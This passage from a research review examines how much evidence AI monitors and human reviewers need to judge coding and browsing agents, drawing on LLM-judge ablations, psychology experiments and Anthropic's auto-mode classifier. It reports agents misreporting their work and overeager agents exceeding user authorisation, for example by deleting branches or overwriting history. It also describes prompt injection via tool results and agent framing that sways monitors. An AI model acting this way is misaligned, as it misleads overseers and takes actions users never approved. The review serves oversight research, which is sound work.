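| Both | 62.1% | 83% | 18% | 0.65 |

By this measure, the judge did slightly worse with the screenshot and text together than with the text alone, but no worse than with the screenshot alone. If more than a third of the runs had succeeded, it would have done better with the screenshot alone than with both. The last three rows differ too little for any of this to be strong evidence of distraction.

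The effect was much larger when the same judge assessed whether the agent had repeated itself unnecessarily. The list of steps shows repetition, but the final screen generally doesn't. The judge caught 59% of the repetitive runs with no screen, 46% with the text and about 18% with the screenshot. It also wrongly flagged fewer runs, so the drop came partly from flagging fewer runs overall. But its informedness fell too, unless nearly three-quarters of all runs were repetitive.

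Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 phone-agent runs that people had labelled. Adding the text description changed one judge's accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Judges that saw 48 screenshots were 2.4 to 7.0 points more accurate than judges that saw only the last one. But when the total number of pixels was held constant, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower with 192 small screenshots than with 48 larger ones. This test can't separate the effect of the number of screenshots from the effect of their sharpness, but an operator with a fixed computing budget faces the same trade-off.

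Designers of such judges have tried to avoid this problem. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) both warn that the last screenshots can miss an important step, while a full set overloads the judge. Both select the relevant screenshots instead, and the second does so separately for each requirement of the task. In *EVIDENT* (2026), one model describes every screenshot in text, and another judges the run from the descriptions. The verdicts agreed with people's 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the length of the run.

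The comparison closest to safety monitoring is in *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o judged whether an agent intended to do something risky, such as opening a link in a phishing email. It read the agent's responses with or without the screenshots. The comparison covered two agents, three versions of the judge's instructions and 13 kinds of risk. Adding screenshots never changed the average share of runs judged unsafe by more than 1.5 percentage points.

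Office software and fake login pages were the main exceptions. Under one version of the instructions, screenshots raised the share of one agent's office runs judged unsafe from 72% to 100%. On the login pages, they lowered the share from 82% to 54% for the same agent and from 62% to 35% for the other. Yang, Shao and colleagues suggest that the judge needed the screenshots to follow a complicated office program, or to see where on a login page the agent meant to click and type. These categories had only 22 and 33 tasks, and under the other instructions the login figures barely changed. The study measured how often the judge called a run unsafe, not whether it was right, so these results don't show whether the screenshots made its verdicts more or less accurate.

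### Sound and captions that should not matter

All these studies concern oversight, but their screenshots usually contained some relevant evidence. Tests of general accuracy can isolate interference better because researchers can add material irrelevant to the answer.

*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to oversight, since its models had to check a claim against evidence. The researchers wrote questions about details in 500 film clips, each one to five minutes long. The misleading version of a question contained one false detail, such as a man in a blue polo shirt when the shirt in the clip was maroon. The possible answers always included "The visual detail in the question is incorrect" and an equivalent option for sound.

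Eight open models answered the misleading visual questions with and without the soundtrack. Removing the sound raised the share of false claims caught by 5.4 to 6.4 percentage points in three models, changed it by between −1.8 and +2.0 points in four, and lowered it by 4.4 points in MiniCPM-o 2.6. When the questions were about sound, removing the picture made little difference to most models but raised Qwen3-Omni's share by 14.4 points. MiniCPM-o 2.6 again did worse with only one channel.

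The three models that improved without sound still missed most of the false visual claims, having caught at most about 16% of them with sound. Nguyen and colleagues report the effect of removing a channel only for misleading questions, so a model might have become more likely to object to any question, accurate or not. This is a serious possibility because the two models that caught the most false claims in the main test, Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also rejected many accurate questions.

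The failure may lie in how the models use the visual information they take in. For most of them, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could tell misleading visual questions from accurate ones 83% to 86% of the time. The wording of the questions alone was enough for 73% accuracy, so the film added a modest amount of information, which the models mostly failed to act on.

In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) ran an experiment less closely related to oversight. They gave six models written problems in arithmetic, science and general knowledge, and attached five seconds of silence, artificial noise or everyday sounds. The text contained everything needed for the answer. Accuracy usually fell by a few points at most, but many more answers changed than the averages suggest. With silence attached, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 79.15% on the arithmetic problems, the same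 as without it, even though 10% of its answers changed, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

Longer and louder sounds had larger effects, and larger models were less affected. Telling the models to focus on whatever contained useful information helped little. Taking a majority vote over eight answers roughly halved the number of changes in most cases, but requires generating eight times as many answers. Some of these problems were probably so close to the limit of a model's ability that any small change to the input would have flipped the answer. Such flips still matter for an overseer that approves irreversible commands.

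Captions can also make models' answers to questions about pictures worse. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Moground*, wrote questions that a model could answer from an image but not from its caption, such as the colour of a flag that the caption never mentions. Seven models first answered from the image alone. Adding the caption turned 3.4% to 13.6% of their correct answers into wrong ones. Meaningless text of the same length did less damage, so the caption's content was partly responsible. Captions also corrected some wrong answers, which these percentages don't count.

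On a harder set of questions, models that were worse at reading passages than images lost more correct answers when an irrelevant image accompanied a passage than when an irrelevant passage accompanied an image. The two models that were slightly worse with images showed the opposite pattern. Across the seven models, the correlation between the gap in ability and the gap in distraction was 0.86. These tests also measure general accuracy, but they suggest that operators should worry most about the channel their monitor reads worst. They don't show whether irrelevant detail in written case files affects human reviewers in the same way.

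### Dangers that only the picture shows

Sometimes a problem is visible only in the picture. In *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an AI assistant for directions to a street, and the attached photograph shows that the road is badly flooded. Other users ask about a medicine or an alcohol lamp that they have photographed. The researchers wrote these questions so that the text would not reveal the danger, which the assistant should warn the user about. They also included safe requests, which the assistant should simply answer.

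| Model | Correct warnings, with image → without | Safe requests answered properly, with image → without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 32.0% → 24.5% | 94.0% → 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.0% → 23.5% | 100% → 98.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 28.5% → 22.0% | 97.5% → 98.5% |

Every model gave fewer correct warnings without the image. For Llama, though, the image also led to more failures on safe requests, which cancels two-thirds of the benefit if the two kinds of error count equally. Even without the image, the models warned correctly in 22% to 25% of the dangerous cases, so some of the questions must have hinted at the danger after all, or the grading must have accepted fairly general warnings.

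A written caption was a poor substitute for the image in two of the three models. The exception was Llama, whose rate of correct warnings rose to 36.5% with a caption, higher than with the image. InternVL did worse with a caption than with no description of the image. Lou and colleagues point out that captions often omit the small detail that makes a scene dangerous. These models were assistants, not monitors, but a monitor that works from descriptions of screenshots could lose evidence in the same way.

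### Watching a person's face for lies

People who judge whether a speaker is lying also have more than one channel: the words, the voice and the demeanour. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of lies and wrongly disbelieved 39% of true statements, which gives an informedness of 0.08.

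People were better at detecting lies they could hear than lies they could only see. This is a reason to doubt that demeanour is good evidence, but it doesn't show that seeing a speaker worsens the judgement of someone who can already hear them. To test that, an experiment has to hide part of the speaker but keep the words.

Some American, British and Canadian judges have barred women from giving evidence in a niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes uncovered, partly because they thought people needed to see a face to detect a lie. In response, *Less is more?* (Leach, Ammar and colleagues, 2016) tested this belief by randomly assigning women to lie or tell the truth, and to wear a niqab, a hijab (which covers the hair but not the face) or no veil. In the first study, 232 people in Canada judged the women's truthfulness. They were more accurate when the women wore either kind of veil than when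 they wore none.

The second study, with 291 people in Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, partly replicated this. Judges again did better with veiled women, and no better than guessing with unveiled ones. But a separate experiment with 60 women and 90 judges found no significant effect of veils on accuracy. Its judges did rely more on the words of women who wore a niqab, as one would expect if a visible face draws attention away from what is said.

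That explanation doesn't fit the hijab, which hides none of the face and still seemed to help. According to Pacific Standard, Leach and colleagues suspect that veils draw attention to the eyes, which would give judges a useful visual cue as well as removing a distracting one. A veil may also change how readily people believe a witness. In another experiment, people who watched a woman's court testimony about a sexual assault found her more credible when she wore a niqab or hijab. This shifts the criterion but doesn't necessarily make anyone better at recognising lies.

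The evidence that covering a face improves lie detection is therefore weak. The courts' assumption that it makes lies harder to detect has little more support. None of these experiments found that a niqab made judges less accurate, though the smaller one could easily have missed a modest loss. Volunteers who lie for an experiment also have much less at stake than witnesses in a trial.

### When a second channel can correct the first

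In *AgentRewardBench*, a judge that had no screenshot made a mistake that one could have prevented. A user had asked an agent to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row, then wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this account. The screenshot would have been an independent check because it came from the browser and did not depend on the agent's interpretation of the page.

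Text can also correct a picture. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a shopping task whose final screen showed cheap shoes and looked like a success. The accessibility tree showed that the agent had searched by keyword instead of opening the right category, and that some prices were above the user's limit. In another task, several judges approved a finished design, but a preview image showed that the text was at the top instead of in the centre. *StructAgent* (2026) also found errors in both directions when it compared screenshots with checks of files and program state. A file check could miss a confirmation that had just appeared on the screen, and the screen could look right when the file was wrong.

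In these cases the second channel contained a fact relevant to the verdict that the first had omitted or got wrong. The silence attached to arithmetic problems contained no such fact, and neither did the final screen when the question was whether an agent had repeated itself, but either could still distract a judge with limited attention. A judge can also mistake two agreeing channels for separate pieces of evidence when one only repeats the other, as often happens with a screenshot and a text description of the same screen.

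The same channel can help a judge with one question and distract it on another, so a fixed set of evidence is unlikely to suit every verdict. The judge could instead fetch what it needs. Shi and colleagues gave two models tools to inspect the computer or search the web. One model's average F1 score rose from 59 to 72 out of 100, and the other's rose from 64 to 77. F1 combines how many successful runs a judge recognises with how often its approvals are right. But the tools also gave these judges evidence that judges without tools never had, so the whole gain can't be credited to letting them choose.

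## Experiments on people who judge with more information

A judge that fetches its own evidence needs to stop at the right time. People find this hard because they tend to grow more confident in a verdict as they read more, even when the verdict doesn't improve. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp showed this in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). He had 32 people, eight clinical psychologists and 24 students, read a patient's life story in four stages. After each stage, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about the patient and estimated how likely they were to be right.

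| Material read so far | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Plus childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| Plus school and college years | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Plus army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

Someone who guessed would average 20%. The small changes in accuracy could be chance, but confidence rose at every stage. The judges overestimated their accuracy by about 7 percentage points at first and by 25 at the end. The extra evidence made their confidence a poor guide to whether they were right, though it did not make their answers worse. That would be a problem for a reviewer who asks for a second opinion only when unsure.

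### Irrelevant detail and the dilution effect

Extra material can also change the judgment. In *The dilution effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to predict, among other things, how much electric shock a student would tolerate. People expected engineering students to tolerate more than music students, but the difference shrank when the description also included irrelevant personal details. Psychologists call evidence diagnostic if it helps to decide between the possible answers. In the dilution effect, nondiagnostic evidence weakens the influence of diagnostic evidence.

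If people had exaggerated the difference between engineers and musicians, the irrelevant details would have made their predictions more accurate by weakening them. But dilution can do a lot of damage when the verdict depends on a threshold. In the earlier example of an overseer with one automatic check, the probability of a flaw was 47% when the check fired, and the overseer flagged anything above 30%. If a page of irrelevant background pulled that estimate halfway back to the overseer's initial 10%, it would fall to about 29%. The overseer would then accept every item, and the catch rate would drop from 80% to zero.

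Psychologists disagree about why dilution happens. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the added details make a person seem a less typical member of the group. An engineering student with a few unexpected traits seems less like an engineer, so people rely less on their stereotype of engineers. In their two experiments, the effect depended on which details they chose, and sufficiently typical details could reverse it. If the same is true of records of work, typical details might strengthen a reviewer's first impression.

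A more charitable explanation is that people assume they are shown something because it matters. This assumption is usually sensible in conversation, and volunteers may extend it to whatever an experimenter gives them. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996) tested whether dilution is a bias, a result of this conversational convention, or a bit of both. They told some participants that someone had screened the information for relevance, told others that it was a random selection, and told a third group nothing about how it was chosen. Some participants also expected to have to justify their judgments.

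The participants who expected to justify themselves showed the dilution effect when they believed the information was screened and when they had heard nothing about it, but not when they believed it was random. Participants who did not have to justify anything showed the effect in all three conditions. So the assumption of relevance explains part of the effect, but some people let irrelevant material influence them even after a warning.

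The explanation affects how a reviewer's screen should be designed. If reviewers dilute good evidence because they think every line of an agent's log is there for a reason, it might be enough to tell them that nobody has screened the log for relevance. If they cannot disregard what they have read, the designer has to remove material. The results from 1996 suggest that a notice would work best on reviewers who must defend their verdicts.

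Later studies disagreed about whether dilution occurs because people assume that all the information they are given is relevant. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), Igou and Bless gave people relevant and irrelevant information about a product, and found no dilution once they had cast doubt on that assumption. Kemmelmeier reanalysed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007) and found "only weak, if any, support" for this explanation. Igou defended it in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), and Kemmelmeier rejected Igou's objections in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened* (2007).

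Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in a paper also called *The dilution effect*, tried to keep participants from treating the evidence as something the experimenter was telling them. They gave 200 people, of whom they kept 185, a summary of a criminal trial in Paris and asked how likely it was that the defendant had committed an assault. Everyone then read that he had repeatedly threatened the victim, and half also read that he took long strides and liked bright clothes. Some participants received these statements as testimony from named witnesses and others as additional information with no source.

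| Source of the statements | Change in belief after the threats alone | Change after the threats and the irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| None given | +9.3 points | +4.8 points |
| Witnesses | +7.4 points | −1.4 points |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution does not come from the conversation between experimenter and participant. But the trial setting may not remove the assumption of relevance, because jurors could reasonably think that a court must have a reason to hear testimony about someone's clothes. The irrelevant testimony also came from an unreliable witness, so it may have made the whole case look weaker.

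A second experiment asked 100 people how a jury would react, and varied which witness made which statement. When a reliable witness described the threats and an unreliable one described the clothes, the irrelevant testimony lowered the estimated belief in guilt from 72% to 64%. When the witnesses swapped roles, the irrelevant testimony made no significant difference. But in that version the testimony about the threats had not raised the estimates, so there was little effect to dilute. Neither experiment shows that the diluted judgments were less accurate, since the participants were estimating a probability with no known right answer.

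### Interviews that made predictions worse

In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) compared judgments with the right answers. They asked 76 students to each interview another student for 20 minutes, using their own questions, and then predict that student's average grade for a particular semester. Before predicting, the interviewers also learned the student's average grade from earlier semesters and were told that this was the best statistical predictor available. Afterwards, 68 of them made the same kind of prediction about a second student they had not interviewed.

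The predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual grades after an interview and 0.61 without one. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and grades rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they had no linear relation. An interviewer who just repeated the earlier average would have reached 0.65.

In a third of the interviews, the interviewee secretly answered at random after the halfway break. The interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and the first letters of a question's last two words determined the reply. Interviewers who received random answers found their interviews as informative as the other interviewers did, and their predictions were no less accurate. Dana and colleagues explain this by "sensemaking", people's ability to build a coherent story about a person from almost any set of answers. An interviewer who hears something unexpected can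 adjust the story and ask a question that fits the new version.

In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, and the interviews did not make predictions worse. The correlation was 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without. Earlier grades predicted much less well for the interviewed students, with a correlation of 0.37, so the interviews had weaker evidence to dilute. When Dana and colleagues combined the two experiments, interviews still made predictions significantly worse overall.

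The first experiment has some weaknesses. Its 76 interviewers predicted only seven different grades, from five interviewees. They always made the prediction without an interview last, so practice may have made it slightly more accurate. Dana and colleagues also acknowledge that people who have just spent 20 minutes on an interview may feel obliged to use it. Employers who interview candidates are under the same pressure, though.

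Dana and colleagues then described the experiment to 169 other students and asked which kind of interview, if any, would help them predict most accurately. More than half ranked having no interview last, and 57% preferred an interview with random answers to none. If reviewers are similar, asking them what they want to see is a poor way to find out what helps them.

### From a model's workings to an agent's trace

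*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested whether showing people how an AI model works helps them catch its mistakes, as researchers had hoped for years. In a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model, and some could also see how it calculated its predictions. Those who could were better at anticipating what a model with few inputs would predict, but worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought this was probably due to information overload.

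These were small models with at most eight inputs, so the result is weak evidence about systems that take hundreds of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites extensive earlier work in which explanations of other kinds of AI often failed to improve people's decisions. It also cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Overseers now have to check an agent's long trace instead of a formula.

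Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser for its user. Its trace includes the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect recipes from a website, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Although participants could change the agent's plan or take over the browser, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 aquarium answers. In six of those ten, the agent had failed to find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

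Nine of the 12 participants complained that the material was long, repetitive or hard to follow, but some of the errors had little to do with length. One participant wanted pizza, garlic puffs and fries, and believed a log entry that said the agent had added three items to the cart, when the cart contained only two. Another saw that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website and trusted it anyway. Nobody did the tasks without a trace, so the study cannot show that the trace caused any of these errors.

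### Wrong answers with a "reasonable" process

The second study compared three ways to summarise a trace, with eight of the same people taking part. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A "citation" version explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the assumptions the agent had made and what had to be true for the answer to be correct, such as a train search covering the right day. Participants judged finished tasks and could open the full trace whichever summary they had.

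| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

(Participants could also reply that they had too little information, and for some tasks the researchers counted this as a correct response.)

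Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The mere presence of supporting evidence reassured others. A sensible plan is weak evidence that each step went well, because an agent can visit the right website and still read the wrong line. The flowchart emphasised the process most and how the agent carried it out least, which may be why people recognised the fewest errors with it.

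The numbers alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. Each summary was tested on different tasks, and only two of the answers for each were wrong. The flowchart and the specification differ by six verdicts, which could be because the flowchart's tasks were harder. Participants also spent about two minutes longer with the specification and consulted the full trace more often. On average, they ranked the original Magentic-UI display below all three summaries in overall preference, but first as an aid to checking. Their confidence in it resembles the students' faith in interviews, although these participants may have been right, since the study did not measure how well anyone did with the original display alone.

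For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most promising features into a new display and recruited 12 new participants. The ordinary display showed the full trace. The new one added a list of requirements and assumptions, with highlights and links to the relevant passages. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. The numbers below of wrong answers caught and right answers rejected are calculated from the study's reported averages.

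| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants caught the same number of errors with either display, and the new display's small gain in accuracy came only from two fewer false alarms. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but were more confident when they missed one. With the ordinary display, they were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. That difference disappeared with the new display, so a manager could no longer have used low confidence to choose which approvals to recheck.

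The researchers had written the list of requirements by hand, following the agent's account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside it. The new display therefore repeated some of the agent's mistakes more prominently, and participants might easily have taken the ticks for a separate check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

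Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Few people would go to that trouble in ordinary use, so the experiment may have hidden a difference that the displays would make there.

### Confident reviewers of faulty code

People can miss errors just as confidently when there is little to read. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it contained a "silent" defect that the check did not catch. Participants could read, edit and run the code and question the agent. The instructions warned them that code could pass the check without meeting every requirement.

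Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%. In four of the other 43, they noticed the defect but did not manage to fix it. After 34 of these 43 tasks, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence across the 43 was nearly as high as on the tasks where they had fixed the defect. Time was a better sign of whether they had fixed it, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on the others.

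Most of the people who missed a defect had looked for one. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the required check. But in 23 tasks their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning an example without a refund could never reveal this defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. In five other tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant.

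More experienced programmers fixed more silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

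A visible failure may also have made people more careful briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

This experiment did not vary the amount of evidence, so it cannot show that extra evidence made anyone's verdict worse. It does suggest how that could happen. A passed check or a rerun example feels like progress to the reviewer even when it could not have exposed the defect. Dana and colleagues' interviewers seem to have made a similar mistake when they found random answers informative.

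### A trace display that helped

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, November 2026) reported a clear success for a different display. The tool, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's actions as a diagram of connected steps, with failed actions in red. Users can click a step to see the matching part of the conversation and log. In a controlled experiment, 20 people with experience of coding agents looked at ten records of an agent's work and answered ten multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error lay or what had caused it. Each person saw five records in VibeTrace and five in the plain text log of OpenCode, the coding tool on which VibeTrace runs. Two versions of the questionnaire swapped which records appeared in each format.

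Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the plain log. VibeTrace also reduced the time per question from 100 seconds to 44. Both differences were statistically significant. Sun and colleagues' organised sessions helped AI monitors in much the same way.

A diagram of steps helped here, whereas the flowchart did poorly in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, but the two studies asked people for different things. Yan and colleagues' questions had answers that a careful reader could find in the record, and a red mark on a failed command makes it much easier to find where something went wrong. By contrast, an estimated ticket price looks just like one that the agent found on the official site, and since no step fails, a diagram has no failure to mark.

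Yan and colleagues also built VibeTrace's diagram from recorded actions, because the developers they interviewed beforehand distrusted summaries written by the agent. The displays in the other study followed the agent's account even where it was wrong. Either difference could explain the contrasting results. Yan and colleagues also wrote the questions used to test their tool. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to accept the agent's work, and a person who can quickly find a failed command may still approve a program with a silent defect.

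### Telling overload from undue trust

A reviewer may miss an error because of overload, where there is too much other material to find it, or because of undue trust, where they have seen enough to catch it but believe the wrong thing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also distinguish the amount of material from approval fatigue and from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

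Overload should ease when someone shortens or reorganises the material. VibeTrace is the clearest example among these studies, because people answered faster and more accurately from a better-organised record. Undue trust should persist even when the important passage is easy to find. The silent defects fit this pattern, since they sat in short functions that participants could read in full. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also fits, because highlights and links seem to have sped up the search without helping participants catch more errors. That case is less clear, because five participants still found the amount of material overwhelming.

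In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment, people failed to correct a large mistake. The original explanation was overload, but trust could also explain the result. People might defer to a model because its workings look sensible, just as the later participants deferred to an agent with a sensible plan. An experiment could separate the two explanations by pointing people directly to the flawed step. If they then reject the work, they had been unable to find the step before. If they still accept it, shortening the record is unlikely to help.

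The distinction matters because the usual remedy for overload, reading only the agent's closing summary instead of the trace, can make undue trust worse. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined how much such summaries leave out in 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. On average, a summary mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the summary could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it had to name just the types of action.

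A summary can reasonably leave out most actions, since few people want to hear about every file an agent opened. But the summaries covered as much of the work in sessions where the user later had to correct the agent as in other sessions, so a reviewer could not treat a thin summary as a warning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the summaries with the agents' earlier plans. The summaries moved closer to the plan as the work departed from it, though in general they were no closer to the plan than to the work. This could mislead someone who approves work because the process sounds reasonable, since the summary would sound more like the original plan when the agent had abandoned it.

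### How far small samples carry

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say their third study had low statistical power, so it could easily miss a real effect. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but with so few verdicts the true catch rates could differ by nearly 30 percentage points in either direction, which means the new display could help considerably or do real harm. The 95% interval for the time saved on finding errors also includes zero. The evidence for a rise in confidence after accepting a wrong answer is only slightly stronger, with an estimate of 0.85 standard deviations and an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

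Small studies are better at showing how people go wrong than how often they do. If six people independently say they accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable, that is good evidence that reviewers reason this way, but not enough to estimate how many errors this reasoning causes in ordinary work. A small sample can also be enough to detect an effect when the effect is large and each person tries both versions, as in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

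More participants would not make up for a shortage of tasks. Oskamp's judges all read about the same patient, and participants in Dana and colleagues' first experiment had only seven grades to predict. In the programming experiment, participants fixed the silent defect 75% of the time in the task about charges and refunds, but only 8% of the time in another task. A different set of six defects could have made the overall figure much higher or lower than 39%.

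## What monitors and reviewers are shown in systems now in use

Companies that sell coding agents have had to decide what an overseer sees without waiting for bigger experiments. The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent and the source of the earlier example of deleted branches. In its "auto mode", a language model called the classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. In March 2026, Anthropic published what the classifier reads, what other inputs the company tried, and how often the classifier was wrong.

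### Commands without the agent's account of them

In Claude Code, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as proposed commands. Claude Code withholds from the classifier the agent's prose, the descriptions the agent attaches to its commands, and everything the tools return. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval, because the user can review the edits later. The classifier checks the remaining, riskier actions, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

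Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action. The classifier is mainly meant to catch what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help does more than the user authorised. Such an agent has no hostile plan that its reasoning could reveal, and its justification may well be sincere, like the motivated reasoning that swayed Howe and Carroll's small monitor.

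Tool results are removed for a different reason. They can contain text written by strangers, including instructions meant to hijack the agent (prompt injection). A separate program scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious. Anthropic says the classifier can usually judge an action without them, since sending passwords to an outside address is wrong no matter what the agent read in a file.

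Anthropic compared its choice with two alternatives:

| What the classifier reads | Result |
|---|---|
| User's messages and commands | The version Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus the agent's prose and the tool results | Did worse on a set of real overeager actions |
| Commands alone | Missed the fewest dangerous actions, but blocked things users had plainly asked for |

The third version would have ranked first on catch rate alone. But the user's messages are the main evidence of what the user wanted, and a classifier without them can't tell an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one.

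The second row is the closest thing to an ablation from a product in wide use, and it agrees with the experiments in which reasoning made monitors worse. But it is weak evidence, because Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives and its set of overeager actions had only 52 items, so each counts for about two percentage points. The set also contained only actions the classifier should block, so it couldn't show whether the fuller record reduced false alarms.

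Anthropic also added the prose and the tool results at the same time, so we can't tell which made the classifier's verdicts worse. It suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read, which would make the problem overload, and that it leaves less room for the agent's framing, which would make the problem undue trust. If the problem was overload, the tool results might have been kept in a better-organised record.

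### Dangerous commands that looked authorised

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the filter flags a command, the model reads the same material again and reasons before deciding.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real commands from Anthropic staff | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
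|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Both stages have the same evidence, so the difference comes from the instructions and the time to reason. On the real actions, informedness is almost the same, at 0.85 for the filter and 0.83 for the whole system. But the second stage removes about 810 false alarms per 10,000 sound commands, which matters a lot when dangerous commands are rare.

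The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history on the server, but the classifier sometimes accepted such a request as permission. It misinterpreted the user's own words, which it needs in order to judge consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

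Anthropic also admits that without tool results, the classifier can't tell where the agent got a name that the user never mentioned, as happened in the branch case. Anthropic's user guide *Choose a permission mode* describes a later rule for one form of this problem. The classifier now blocks certain sweeping deletions when the command gives their target only as a variable whose value came from output the classifier wasn't shown. The block clears if the user names the exact path or the agent writes it out in the command. Writing it out shows the classifier what the agent will delete, but not where the agent got the path.

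### Adding evidence the agent did not write

Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier more evidence as well as more rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about the environment it protects, such as whether a repository (a project's store of code) is public and whether it holds unsaved work.

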